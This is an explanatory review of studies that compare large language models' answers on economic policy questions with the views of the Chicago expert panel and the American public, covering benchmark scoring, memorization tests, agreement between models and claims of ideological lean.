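# How language models' economic views compare with those of economists and the public

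## What economists and the public believe, and how models are asked

People regularly ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about tariffs, taxes and wages. The models' answers may resemble the views of academic economists, those of the general public, or neither. To find out, researchers ask the models questions that economists or poll respondents have already answered and compare the replies. How much this comparison means depends on what economists and the public believe, and on whether the economists' view should count as the right answer.

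### The expert panel

Researchers usually take economists' views from the expert panel, a group of academic economists polled on current policy by the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Older work calls it the IGM panel, after the center's predecessor, the Initiative on Global Markets. The American panel had 41 members in its early years, all senior faculty. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) reports that the organizers represented seven top departments equally (Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale) and included economists of different ages, sexes and political leanings. The center now runs European and finance panels too, and its *US Economic Experts Panel* page puts the American and European membership at over 80.

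A poll consists of one or more statements, such as that a certain tariff will raise employment. The center usually sends panelists a draft first so they can point out vague wording. Each panelist then picks strongly agree, agree, uncertain, disagree or strongly disagree, or declines to give an opinion, and rates their confidence from 1 to 10. Many add a one-line comment. The center publishes all of this under the panelists' names, with two tallies, one raw and one weighted by confidence. The two can differ a lot. When the European panel considered whether Germany's constitutional limit on deficits was a substantial constraint on public investment, 53% agreed on the raw count and 73% on the weighted one, according to the Clark Center's *On Economics and Dentistry*.

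Gordon and Dahl examined 80 early questions and found that only 6% of answers opposed the consensus, and that on 32 of the questions none did. This is a narrow measure of disagreement because it doesn't count "uncertain" answers as dissent, and about a quarter of all answers were "uncertain" or "no opinion". If every departure from the modal (most common) answer counts as disagreement, the figure rises to 30%. Agreement was higher on questions with more research behind them, and the share of uncertain answers was about 25 percentage points lower where a large literature existed than where there was none. Some questions were contested, meaning that they divided economists themselves. For example, the panel split almost evenly between agreement, disagreement and uncertainty over whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly boost American exports.

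### How far away the public is

Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, put 19 of the panel's questions to representative samples of about 1,000 American households, in survey waves between December 2011 and December 2012. They took out some jargon, then compared the percentage of each group that agreed. The average gap was 35 percentage points. A few of the items give the flavor:

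| Statement, in short | Public agreeing | Panelists agreeing | Panelists uncertain or without opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School vouchers would leave most students better off | 56% | 51% | 43% |
| The 2009 stimulus will bring benefits above its costs | 43% | 53% | 33% |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 46% | 92% | 3% |
| NAFTA left the average American better off | 46% | 95% | 5% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 76% | 11% | 31% |
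| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 23% | 93% | 5% |

NAFTA was the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. "Buy American" rules require the federal government to favor domestic goods in its purchases.

The gap was generally widest where economists agreed most. It tended to be about four points narrower for every ten points more uncertainty among the panelists, though with just 19 questions this relation is significant only at the 10% level. The pattern is also partly arithmetic, since public agreement on these questions ranged from 23% to 76% and any statement that united the experts was therefore bound to produce a gap of more than 20 points. "Buy American" doesn't fit the pattern very well, because the gap was 64 points even though almost a third of the panelists had no firm view.

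Ignorance of what economists think explains little of this. Sapienza and Zingales asked a new sample three questions after telling them that "nearly all economic experts agree." Support for the carbon tax rose from 23% to 26%, and support for the claim about NAFTA rose from 46% to 51%, but the share who thought stock prices were hard to predict fell from 55% to 42%.

Sapienza and Zingales favor the explanation that economists and the public answer different questions. Unlike ordinary people, the economists on the panel read a statement literally and grant the usual assumptions. For example, nearly every panelist accepted that the stimulus program lowered unemployment, which would be true if it created one job, but only about half thought it was worth the money. The public gave both statements much the same answer. On the carbon tax, the problem was trust in the government. The researchers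 asked people who preferred car standards whether they would switch to a gasoline tax if the government promised to offset it with cuts in other taxes, and only 17% said they would. Asked why not, 51% said they did not trust the government to return the money.

Nordhaus and Rivers (2023), in *The People and the Experts*, took a less favorable view of the public. They put the same questions, in the same words, to 2,056 members of YouGov's American polling panel and 36 of the 43 members of the expert panel. Their questions were simpler than Sapienza and Zingales's. They scored answers from −1 (complete disagreement with the expert view) to +1 (complete agreement). On whether free trade's long-run gains outweigh its effects on jobs, the experts averaged 0.62 and the public −0.04. On whether supply and demand, rather than speculators, drive oil prices, the experts averaged 0.66 and the public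 0.08. The public scored higher on whether inequality has grown (0.45, against 0.81 for the experts). On average, a quarter of the public answered "don't know", and Nordhaus and Rivers describe people as more uninformed than misinformed on these questions. Ideology, religion and trust in institutions predicted the answers better than education did.

Nordhaus and Rivers blame missing knowledge and the influence of politics, while Sapienza and Zingales blame distrust of economists' assumptions. They disagree partly because Nordhaus and Rivers define a correct answer as one that matches the panel's opinion, so a person who understands the case for free trade and rejects it counts as lacking knowledge. The experiment by Sapienza and Zingales also has a weakness, since a single sentence invoking authority can't teach people much. Both explanations could easily be right about different people.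 The distinction matters later for training, because an uninformed person's errors may go in any direction, while a distrustful person will keep leaning the same way.

Public opinion also changes over time and with the wording of the question. Verasight's *Nearly three-quarters of Americans say free trade agreements are good* (2026) reports that 73% of American adults considered such agreements good for the country in March 2026. That is far above the 46% who agreed about NAFTA in the earlier survey, but the newer question covered trade agreements in general, and its published results show only "good" and "bad". Economists and the public still disagree on other questions. The Economics Observatory put ten of the panel's newer statements to 100 members of the public and found that, among those with an opinion, 66% of the public but 12% of the economists blamed a significant part of recent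 American inflation on dominant companies using their market power. The average gap was 25 points, but this excludes everyone who was uncertain, so it doesn't show that the earlier gap of 35 points has shrunk.

### Why the panel is not an answer key

Sapienza and Zingales warn against using the panel's opinions as a policy tool. There are also several reasons to be careful about treating the panel's modal answer as the truth and grading a model against it.

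The panel is small and drawn from a narrow part of the profession. The Economics Observatory counted six women among its 41 members and an average age of 61. In *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, the economist Daniel Klein argues that the panel's consensus isn't the profession's, citing a 2010 survey of 299 economics professors on 17 policy reforms. He sees consensus on perhaps four of the reforms, most clearly on international trade, and only 49.3% of the professors opposed raising the minimum wage. But Klein's survey measured support for reforms, while the panel's questions are more often about what a policy would do, so the results can differ even if each measures what it was meant to.

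Researchers also dispute whether the panel has political camps. Gordon and Dahl looked for clusters of like-minded panelists and found none. Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident?*, studied 51 panelists and cite earlier work that found an axis running from free markets to state intervention. They find that economists with ideologically consistent views report more confidence than their colleagues, but only on topics close to that divide. This is a particular problem for the confidence-weighted tallies, which would give those economists more weight on the questions where ideology matters most.

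Many items mix facts with values. A poll on tripling tariffs on Chinese steel and aluminum, listed by the Clark Center, had three parts: whether the tariffs would raise employment in the steel industry, whether they would raise prices, and whether the gains for the American economy would outweigh the losses. Two economists could agree on every number in the first two parts and still disagree on the third if one cared more about steelworkers. In its essay on dentistry, the Clark Center likewise notes that reasonable people weigh unemployment against inflation, or equity against efficiency, differently.

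The claim that NAFTA left Americans better off rests on models and estimates of what would have happened without it. Panelists know this. In comments on the Clark Center's trade poll, Nancy Stokey called the gains probably "very small", and several others stressed that the statement was only about the average. Panelists were franker in their comments on the Clark Center's *Buy American* poll. Four agreed that the rules significantly help manufacturing employment, nine were uncertain and 19 disagreed, mostly on the basis of theory and hunch. David Autor, who disagreed, admitted to relying on a prior belief: "I've not seen any rigorous analysis." Darrell Duffie agreed, but added that this did not make the rules a good idea. William Nordhaus, who later surveyed the public, answered "uncertain" and found the question too confusing. The majority view has held up reasonably well. A newer National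 Bureau of Economic Research study, discussed in a Japan Times commentary (2024), found such rules costly and at best modestly effective at creating jobs.

Expert answers can also shift with time and phrasing. In 2019, 42% of the panel agreed that robots and artificial intelligence were likely to increase long-term unemployment substantially, and 24% disagreed. When Nordhaus and Rivers asked a simplified version in 2022, 16% agreed and 75% disagreed. A model that gave the same answer to both versions would match the panel in one year and contradict it in the other. Nordhaus and Rivers also tested the effect of wording by showing half the panelists the statement that income differences primarily reflect skill and effort, and the other half its exact negation, made by adding the words "do not". The first group came out slightly against the original claim (−0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1), while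 the second, after reversing the sign, came out clearly in favor of it (0.44). The test included only 34 economists, but the difference was statistically significant.

### Closer to economists, or further left or right

A model's distance from economists and its place on a left–right scale are separate measurements that are easily confused. Among people with an opinion in the Economics Observatory's comparison, 80% of the public and 7% of the economists thought that banning large companies from charging excessive prices during a market shock would serve the economy well. A model that moves toward the economists on this question moves toward free markets, which most Americans would call a move to the right. But 92% of the economist panel and 46% of the public agreed that Barack Obama's 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment, so a model that moves toward the economists on that question moves toward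 a Democratic president's position. A model that made both moves would end up much closer to economists, while its average position on a left–right scale might hardly change.

Sapienza and Zingales tested whether politics could explain the gap they had found. They compared the panel with the members of the public who most resembled the panelists in outlook, Democrats with at least a middling trust in markets. The gap shrank from 35 points to 30, so most of the disagreement is not partisan. The economist Bryan Caplan had reached a similar conclusion from a 1996 survey of economists and ordinary Americans. *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (Caplan, 2002) rejected the idea that economists' self-interest alone explains the differences. In a later reply to critics, Caplan wrote that the gap between economists and the public is much larger than the gap between the public's far left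 and far right.

On a single item, however, an expert answer can be identical to a partisan one. In *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*, Caplan complains that the panel's stimulus answers are roughly what one would expect from non-experts with two Democrats for every Republican. If a model agrees that the stimulus worked, that answer alone could reflect either macroeconomics or a party line. A test needs some items on which the economists' view is left-leaning and others on which it is right-leaning.

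### How training could reward a popular mistake

Developers train language models in stages. A base model has learned only to predict text, so if someone types in a question about NAFTA, it continues in whatever style the wording suggests, such as that of a textbook, a newspaper column or a forum argument. A tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Part of this training is preference tuning, which rewards the answers that human raters, or a reward model that imitates them, score more highly. Developers show raters pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model to predict the choice. The reward model can then score far more answers than any group of people could read.

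Suppose now that the raters hold the public's views on economics. One answer says that "Buy American" rules bring back factory jobs, another says that they do little for employment, and the two are equally clear and polite. If the raters choose the answer they believe, and split as the public did in the survey, about 76% prefer the first. A common form of reward model gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

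P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

To reproduce a preference of 76%, the scores must differ by ln(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15, in favor of the popular answer. Preference tuning then makes the model more likely to give that answer. Hiring ten times as many raters doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 1.15 more precise. Caplan (2007) makes the same point about elections in *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters*, arguing that mistakes cancel out in a large electorate only if they are random rather than shared.

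This is the rater-error hypothesis, and its prediction is narrower than the claim that preference tuning makes models populist. On free trade, the public in Nordhaus and Rivers's survey averaged almost exactly zero. Raters with similar views would split about evenly, so the two answers would score nearly the same, and tone or length would decide which one won. The push away from economists should appear where public opinion leans firmly the other way, as on "Buy American" or price gouging. If hearing that nearly all economists favor a carbon tax moves only three people in a hundred, as in the experiment that told people the experts' view, an answer that cites the consensus may not persuade many raters either.

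There are good reasons to doubt that it works so neatly in practice. Raters aren't a random sample of the public, their instructions may tell them to check facts, and they may reward a careful or balanced manner whatever the conclusion. The surveys described here measured what Americans believe, but none of them studied the people who rate models' answers. A popular mistake in a tuned model could also come from the base model's training text, since the internet contains plenty of popular economics. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to ask a base model and the tuned model built from it the same questions and compare their answers.

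### Own answers and imitations

Researchers can ask a model whether "Buy American" rules raise manufacturing employment, or they can ask how an economist or a retired machinist in Ohio would answer that question. The first approach elicits the model's own answer, meaning only the output it produces when nobody has assigned it a role. The second elicits an imitation. A model can answer yes to one and no to the other without being inconsistent, just as a pollster can predict the views of people they disagree with.

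Published studies use both approaches, and the difference is easy to miss in a headline result. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, tell each model at the start of the prompt that it is "an expert academic economist". A high score there shows that the model can produce the panel's view when told to speak as an economist, but not what it would tell someone worried about their job at a steel mill. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, have a model imitate the public instead. They gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the demographic characteristics of respondents to a Bank of England survey and compared its views on inflation with the households' views. Research using OpinionQA, a set of American poll questions adapted for language models, has used both approaches.

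The choice of prompt matters especially for testing the rater-error hypothesis. Preference tuning could change the views a model expresses by default without changing its ability to reproduce economists' views. The model would then still match the panel when prompted to answer as an economist, so a study that used only that prompt would miss the change.

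## Models' answers compared with an expert panel

In March 2026, Gürdal and Torul asked 15 language models about almost every proposition in the expert panel's archive. They collected 534 polls published between November 2011 and January 2026 and dropped items that weren't about economics or that depended on a link or an image. That left 885 propositions, with 45,983 responses from 179 economists. The archive includes the European and finance panels, but 759 of the propositions went to the American panel, so the results mostly concern the views of economists at American universities.

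The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI (the maker of Grok) and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers tested one older release and two newer ones from each developer. They used the same prompt to instruct all 15 models to answer as an expert academic economist and to give one of the panel's five answers, a reason of one or two sentences, and a confidence rating. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. Each answer is the model's most likely reply, so the study can't show how often the model would have said something else. The researchers also left optional reasoning modes off, so the results may understate what some models can do.

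### Three ways to score an answer

Gürdal and Torul number the answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and exclude panelists without an opinion when finding the panel's most common answer. A model's answer is an exact match if it is the most common answer, and a near match if it is that answer or one next to it on the scale. They also calculate the correlation, across all the propositions, between the model's number and the average of the experts' numbers.

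In a hypothetical example, 40 panelists respond to the statement that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. Twelve strongly agree, 16 agree, eight are uncertain and four disagree. The modal answer is "agree" and the average is (12×5 + 16×4 + 8×3 + 4×2)/40 = 3.9. A model that answers "uncertain" gets a near match but not an exact one.

A correlation can't be calculated from a single item, but the item still raises or lowers the overall correlation. Suppose the model's answers average 3.4 across the whole questionnaire and the experts' answers average 3.5. The item then contributes (3 − 3.4) × (3.9 − 3.5) = −0.16 to the sum used to calculate the correlation. The contribution is negative because the model agreed less than usual with a statement that the experts agreed with more than usual.

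Each measure has a weakness. Near match is very generous, since a model that answered "uncertain" every time would score a near match on every item whose modal answer wasn't one of the two extremes. Exact match is oddly strict, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different answers and the models almost never chose "strongly agree". Correlation can reveal that a model gives the same answer to everything, but it can't detect a constant bias, so a model that always landed half a point below the experts' average would have a perfect correlation.

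Here are ten of the 15 models, with the rate at which individual panelists chose their own panel's modal answer:

| | Exact match | Near match | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 93.0% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 94.0% | 0.78 |
| Grok 4 | 59.0% | 91.9% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 0.75 |
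| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.1% | 92.4% | 0.51 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.8% | 88.9% | 0.58 |
| *Individual panelists* | 52.4% | | |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% | 0.65 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 0.66 |

With 885 propositions, each exact match rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the models in the middle of the table are nearly tied. Some models with similar exact match rates differ in correlation. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 both chose the modal answer about 58% of the time, but their correlations were 0.51 and 0.69. Newer models aren't reliably better. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-5.1, and Grok 4.1 scored almost 14 points below Grok 4, partly because it answered "uncertain" less than 1% of the time and so missed nearly every proposition for which that was the modal answer.

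Thirteen of the 15 models beat the individual panelists' score of 52.4%, but that score is easy to beat. It is the average share of opinions that went to the most popular answer. In the rent control example, only 16 of the 40 economists (40%) match their own panel's modal answer, while a model that answers "agree" matches it completely. A model that had learned only what most economists say would score far above 52.4%, without knowing more than any of them. The best models are still a long way from 100%.

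A more useful floor would be the score of a program that always answered "agree", which Gürdal and Torul don't report. That score could be quite high, since about 41% of the opinions panelists gave were "agree".

### Errors follow disagreement more than dates

Models matched the panel less often on questions from after 2019, and did worst on those from 2024 and 2025. This may be because models know less about recent events. Gürdal and Torul tested this explanation with a regression that predicts, for each question, the average distance between the 15 models' answers and the modal answer. With the year as the only predictor, this distance grew by 0.007 points a year on the five-point scale, or a tenth of a point over the whole period. The trend is significant only at the 10% level.

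The researchers then controlled for how contested each question was, using the standard deviation of the experts' answers and the share of experts who were uncertain. The coefficient on the year fell to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, while both measures of disagreement had clear effects. Other things equal, the error was about 0.22 points larger when the standard deviation was half a point larger, and 0.16 points larger when the share of uncertain experts was 20 percentage points higher. In separate regressions for each model, five models showed a time trend before the researchers controlled for disagreement, but only one did afterwards.

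So models do worse on recent questions mainly because economists are more divided on them. But disagreement among economists explains only a small part of why models do worse on some questions than others. The regression with both measures of disagreement accounts for about 9% of the variation in error between questions, and adding each question's field of economics raises that to 12%.

Gürdal and Torul conclude that models depend on a clear consensus in their training text. This is plausible, and it would resemble Gordon and Dahl's finding that economists themselves agree more where the research literature is large. However, the modal answer of a divided panel is also a poor benchmark. If 13 panelists agree, 12 are uncertain and 12 disagree, the modal answer is "agree", but two people changing their minds could make it "disagree". A model that answers "disagree" is scored as two points off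 even though about a third of the experts gave the same answer. Even a model with a perfect understanding of the debate would have larger errors on such questions.

Asking a model the same question many times at a higher temperature could help separate the two explanations. The spread of its answers might resemble the spread of the experts' votes if the model had learned how they were divided, but might not if it was simply confused. The study has only one answer per question, so it can't be used to make this comparison.

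Every model also matched the panel less often on propositions about what should happen than on propositions about what is the case. The gap ranged from 2.7 points (Claude 3 Haiku) to 15.6 points (Grok 3). Gürdal and Torul used keywords to sort the propositions, putting 134 in the first group and 751 in the second. Keywords are a crude way to sort, and the comparison doesn't adjust for how divided the experts were. Still, the result supports the concern that a single match rate reflects both a model's grasp of economics and its agreement with economists' priorities.

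### Whether the models remembered the answers

The panel's votes are public, and newspapers and blogs discuss them, so they may well be in a model's training data. A high match rate could then reflect memorization of the polls rather than any ability to work through an economic question.

A model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. If the model relies on remembered answers, its error should jump on polls published just after that date. Researchers can test for this with a regression discontinuity design. They fit one line to the errors before the cutoff and another to the errors after it, then measure the gap between the lines at that date. The gap isolates the effect of the missing text only if nothing else about the questions changes at the same time.

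Gürdal and Torul applied the test to two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, because there were too few polls after the newer models' cutoffs. They used polls from the year and a half on each side of the cutoff. Gemini's error rose by 0.213 points at the cutoff (p = 0.028). Haiku's fell by 0.053 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.664). The researchers take this as a sign that the two model families generalize differently, though they accept that the null result for Haiku doesn't prove that it reasons its way to answers.

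Even the cautious version is too strong. The archive has about 60 propositions a year, so each test uses about 190 questions, with far fewer close to the cutoff, where they matter most. Finding a significant result for one model and not for the other also doesn't show that the models differ significantly. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the published p-values imply that the two jumps differ by about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. Even if the difference is real, it is between two particular models, whose developers made different choices about nearly everything.

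The researchers also measured how closely each model's stated reasons repeated the wording of the question. After the cutoff, Haiku's reasons repeated it less. Gemini's repeated it more, but the change was not significant at the 5% level. Gürdal and Torul count this as further evidence that Haiku was reasoning and Gemini was not. That inference seems weak, because a model can paraphrase a question without reasoning more about it.

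The jump for Gemini makes it likely that memory raised at least one model's score. Nobody knows how much memory contributed to the scores of the 13 models without a test. Most of the archive is older than any of these models, so their match rates mainly reflect questions whose answers were already online when the models were trained. A model's record on polls from after its training cutoff is a better guide to how it will answer questions about new policies, such as next month's tariff, but there are not many of those polls yet.

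### Models agree with each other more than economists do

Gürdal and Torul also compared the models with one another, using all 105 possible pairs. For comparison they took 3,419 pairs of economists who had at least 100 questions in common. The settled and contested questions in this table are the thirds of the archive with the smallest and largest spread of expert votes:

| Share of questions with the same answer | Pairs of models | Pairs of economists |
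|---|---|---|
| All questions | 69.4% | 39.1% |
| Settled questions | 79.6% | 46.5% |
| Contested questions | 61.0% | 31.2% |

Pairs of models gave the same answer more often than pairs of economists did, and some of that 30-point gap comes from how the models use the scale. About 60% of the models' answers were "agree", while the economists spread theirs more widely. If everyone picked answers at random, in the proportions their group actually used, two models would give the same answer about 44% of the time and two economists about 28%. That 16-point difference is about half of the gap. The rest looks like real similarity, since correlation, which depends less on how often each answer comes up, is also higher for pairs of models (0.65) than for pairs of economists (0.37).

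The prompt probably also helps explain why the models agree with each other more than the panelists do. Each panelist answers as an individual, with their own specialty and quirks, while the models were all told to be an expert economist, and the natural way to follow that instruction is to give the typical economist's answer. Fifteen graduate students given the same instruction might also agree with each other more than 15 professors do.

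Two models from the same developer agreed 70.8% of the time, only slightly more than two from different developers, which agreed 69.2% of the time. The similarity between models must therefore come from something the developers share. This could be internet text or similar tuning methods, but the study provides no way to tell which. Pairs of models agreed a little less on newer questions, with 72% agreement on those from 2011–2018 and 66% on those from 2024–2026.

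More worrying, the models agree with each other more often than with the panel. On average, a model chose the panel's modal answer 57.8% of the time. Two typical models therefore can't both match the panel on more than about 58% of the questions, yet they give the same answer on 69.4%. This means that on at least 11% of the questions, both give the same answer and it differs from the panel's. A person who asks three chatbots about a tariff and gets the same answer from each shouldn't treat that as three independent opinions.

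### Votes nearer Chicago, reasons nearer MIT

American economists jokingly call departments around the Great Lakes, which trust markets, "freshwater" and those on the coasts, which see more need for government, "saltwater". Gürdal and Torul count Chicago and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, as freshwater, and Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. They checked whether a model's vote was more likely to match one group than the other on questions that economists from both had answered.

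The models leaned slightly toward freshwater economists, with ten of the 15 closer to that group than to saltwater economists. Among the five models that the study reports in detail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match a freshwater economist, and 1.9 points more likely to match a saltwater one, than to match an economist in neither group. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek Reasoner leaned the same way by smaller amounts, and GPT-5.2 didn't lean either way.

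This evidence is weak. If each model's two estimates are treated as independent, only Claude's gap is more than twice its standard error. Fifteen coin tosses produce ten or more heads about 15% of the time, and these 15 models are much less independent than coin tosses.

The data may also be a problem, because the regression uses all 45,983 responses, which appear to include the 17.9% in which a panelist gave no opinion. No model could match those. Economists who abstain less often than their colleagues would then look closer to every model, whatever they believe. This might explain why the models seem closer to both the freshwater and saltwater groups than to everyone else. It might also explain the "Nobel premium" that Gürdal and Torul found in 13 of the 15 models, which were 0.7 to 3.0 points more likely to match a Nobel laureate than another panelist.

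An economist's employer is only a rough guide to their ideology. In *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*, Caplan says he asked Anil Kashyap, who helped run the panel, about its ideological diversity, and Kashyap replied that there was no public data on the members' political views. There is better data for the wider profession. The survey that Klein cites asked economics professors how they voted, and the average answers of Democratic and Republican voters were often far apart. But Gordon and Dahl found no liberal and conservative camps within the panel. If they are right, a small lean toward one set of universities may be very weak evidence of a political lean.

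In the study, all 15 models also matched American panelists more often than European ones, by 3.2 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's case. The researchers suggest that this is because the training text contains too much American commentary. But the two panels had only one proposition in common, so this mostly compares answers to different questions, and the European questions may have been harder.

The models' votes leaned freshwater, but their written reasons leaned the other way. (The paper's abstract places the freshwater lean in the reasoning, but its detailed results find it in the votes.) The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate three well-known economists on all 885 propositions: Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley, and John Cochrane of Hoover, who is much more skeptical of government intervention than the other two. Software then placed the imitations and the models'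 own reasons on the five-point scale by comparing their wording with sample answers.

On average, the models were closest to the simulated Acemoglu and furthest from the simulated Cochrane, but the distances were nearly the same (1.10 and 1.16). The difference was clearer on the 346 propositions where the two simulated economists were at least two points apart. On these, 14 of the 15 models were closer to the simulated Acemoglu, while Grok 4.1 leaned slightly toward the simulated Cochrane. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 Chat leaned furthest, siding with the simulated Acemoglu about 55% of the time and with the simulated Cochrane about 30%.

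The simulated economists' answers are weak evidence of what the real economists think. Claude, one of the 15 models under study, wrote the answers for all three. If its Acemoglu sounds like a generic mainstream economist and its Cochrane sounds like a caricature, other models' answers will be closer to the simulated Acemoglu's, whatever the models' politics. Gürdal and Torul report no check of the imitations against the three economists' actual statements or votes. The simulated Cochrane and Saez had a correlation of only 0.14, compared with an average of 0.37 for pairs of real panelists. The real Cochrane and Saez might disagree that much, but Claude could also have exaggerated the disagreement between two famous opponents.

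In a simpler comparison, the study's appendix matches each model with the panelist whose votes correlated most strongly with the model's. For eight of the 15 models, this was Raj Chetty, a Harvard economist known for research on social mobility. Grok 3's closest match was Paola Sapienza and DeepSeek Reasoner's was Luigi Zingales, who together measured the gap between the panel and the public. The matches show little sign of a Chicago-school lean, but they don't establish a left-wing one either, because the best match out of 179 people is likely to be someone whose votes are close to the panel's average.

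Gürdal and Torul suggest that models' reasoning resembles that of saltwater economists, but their votes resemble those of freshwater economists. The simpler explanation is that neither measure is good enough to show that the models lean toward either school.

### What the expert role leaves out

The study's researchers told every model to answer as an economist. They could have measured the effect of this role by asking the same 885 questions again without the first sentence of the prompt. Iadisernia and Camassa used this kind of control when they had GPT-4o reproduce the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. GPT-4o played 2,368 characters with some connection to economics, and they also collected 100 forecasts with no character to isolate the effect of the role.

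Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, asked two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, without giving them an expert role, for a short reason and a yes-or-no vote on a range of policies. All four models sided with the experts on the five topics that the researchers treated as settled, which were carbon emissions, genetically modified food, fluoride in water, vaccination, and the benefits of free trade. On contested policies, their votes leaned liberal. The researchers also included a reversed version of each policy, a sensible precaution given how much the words "do not" changed economists' own answers in Nordhaus and Rivers's survey. But with free trade as the only economics topic among the five, this is thin evidence about economics, and a yes-or-no vote leaves no room for "uncertain".

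In the same experiment, the models' answers changed substantially with the task they were assigned. Fulay and colleagues invented 100 American voters and had the models vote on their behalf. When Claude Sonnet predicted how each voter would vote on the contested policies, its predictions matched its own default vote 57% of the time. When it instead estimated what would be best for each voter, giving most weight to the long term, the match rate was 72%. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 63% to 83%. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% between the two tasks. Given shifts this large, it would be risky to assume that a model playing an economist answers the same way as one with no role.

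Coupé (2024), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeatedly asked ChatGPT questions from several surveys of economists. The older version, based on GPT-3.5, gave strongly opinionated answers. Coupé calls it a "one-handed economist", after the old complaint that economists always add "on the other hand". GPT-4o answered much more like an average economist, which fits its fairly high score in Gürdal and Torul's study. Yet Coupé found little evidence that widespread use of GPT-4o could narrow the gap between economists and the public. GPT-4o was also about as likely to favor the financial advice in popular books as the advice of professors, and more likely than economists to accept unorthodox views about their profession. These findings are compatible because a model can answer like economists over most of a long questionnaire without agreeing with them on the few questions where the public disagrees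 with them most.

An overall match rate can't show this because it doesn't record the direction of a model's misses. If the panel's modal answer to a question like the one on "Buy American" rules is "disagree" and most of the public agrees, a model that answers "agree" and a model that answers "strongly disagree" both miss, but only the first errs toward the public's view. Gürdal and Torul had no sample of the public to compare with. The 19 questions that Sapienza and Zingales put to American households came from this panel, so a researcher could score the models' answers to them against both groups.

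The study also included no base model, so it can't show whether preference tuning moves models closer to economists or further from them. Gürdal and Torul suggest that changes in alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves, probably caused the sharp drop between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. They may be right, but they didn't test this, and two releases can also differ in their training text and in many other ways.

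A model that matches the panel isn't necessarily right. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge this, noting that the most common answer may be the choice of only 40% of the experts. If a model disagreed with the panel because it understood a tariff better, their scoring would count its answer as an error.

Forecasts avoid this problem because they can be checked against what later happened. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) built artificial forecasters from the characteristics of real participants in that survey and gave them the economic data available at the time. The artificial forecasters' predictions were similar to those of the human forecasters and often more accurate. A model that disagrees with the experts can therefore be shown to be right, though a model "forecasting" past years may have seen the outcomes in its training data. Most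 of the panel's questions will never get such a clear answer. Researchers can still score models on causal questions in economics instead of comparing them with the panel's votes. *EconCausal* (2025) does this, and three economists answered some of the same questions for comparison.

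## Tests against published research and policy trade-offs

Researchers can test models without relying on the panel's opinions by asking about effects that economists have already measured. They can also avoid disputed facts by telling the model what a policy will do and seeing which consequences affect its answer. A study of each kind has found that models lean toward government intervention or toward the left. The measurements are useful, but they are much weaker evidence of a political leaning than they appear to be.

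### Predicting what a study found

*EconCausal* is a set of 10,490 findings from 2,595 empirical papers. Each item gives a treatment, an outcome and a short description of the setting, such as a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession. The model predicts whether the effect was positive, negative, not statistically significant, or mixed. The correct answer is the result reported for the paper's preferred analysis.

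The papers are National Bureau of Economic Research working papers from 1991 to 2025 that later appeared in one of eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini extracted findings from each paper three times, and the researchers kept those that appeared at least twice. A filter based on quality scores from three other models then removed 27.3% of these findings. Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the study, checked a sample of 206 findings and approved 86.6% of those that had passed the filter. The answer key therefore contains some errors, though the professors rarely objected to the direction of an effect.

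The best models answered about 84% of the economics questions correctly, but all of them did poorly when a study had found no significant effect. Accuracy in those cases averaged only 19% across 19 models and all the benchmark's tasks, because models nearly always predict that a policy has an effect.

### Findings on which two camps disagree

Several of the same researchers then looked for an ideological tilt. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had four models (a GPT, a Claude, a Qwen and a Grok) read every item and state what effect a person who favors markets and limited government would expect, and what effect a person who favors active intervention would expect. They told the models that most findings aren't ideological. For example, both camps expect an oil price shock to raise inflation, but they disagree about whether a higher minimum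 wage reduces employment.

Lee and colleagues first selected the items for which at least three of the four models assigned the two camps different expectations. They then set each camp's expectation by majority vote and kept the items where the two still differed. This left 1,056 items, or 10.1% of the total. They call these items "ideology-contested", but economists may well agree about many of them, so "split items" is a safer name.

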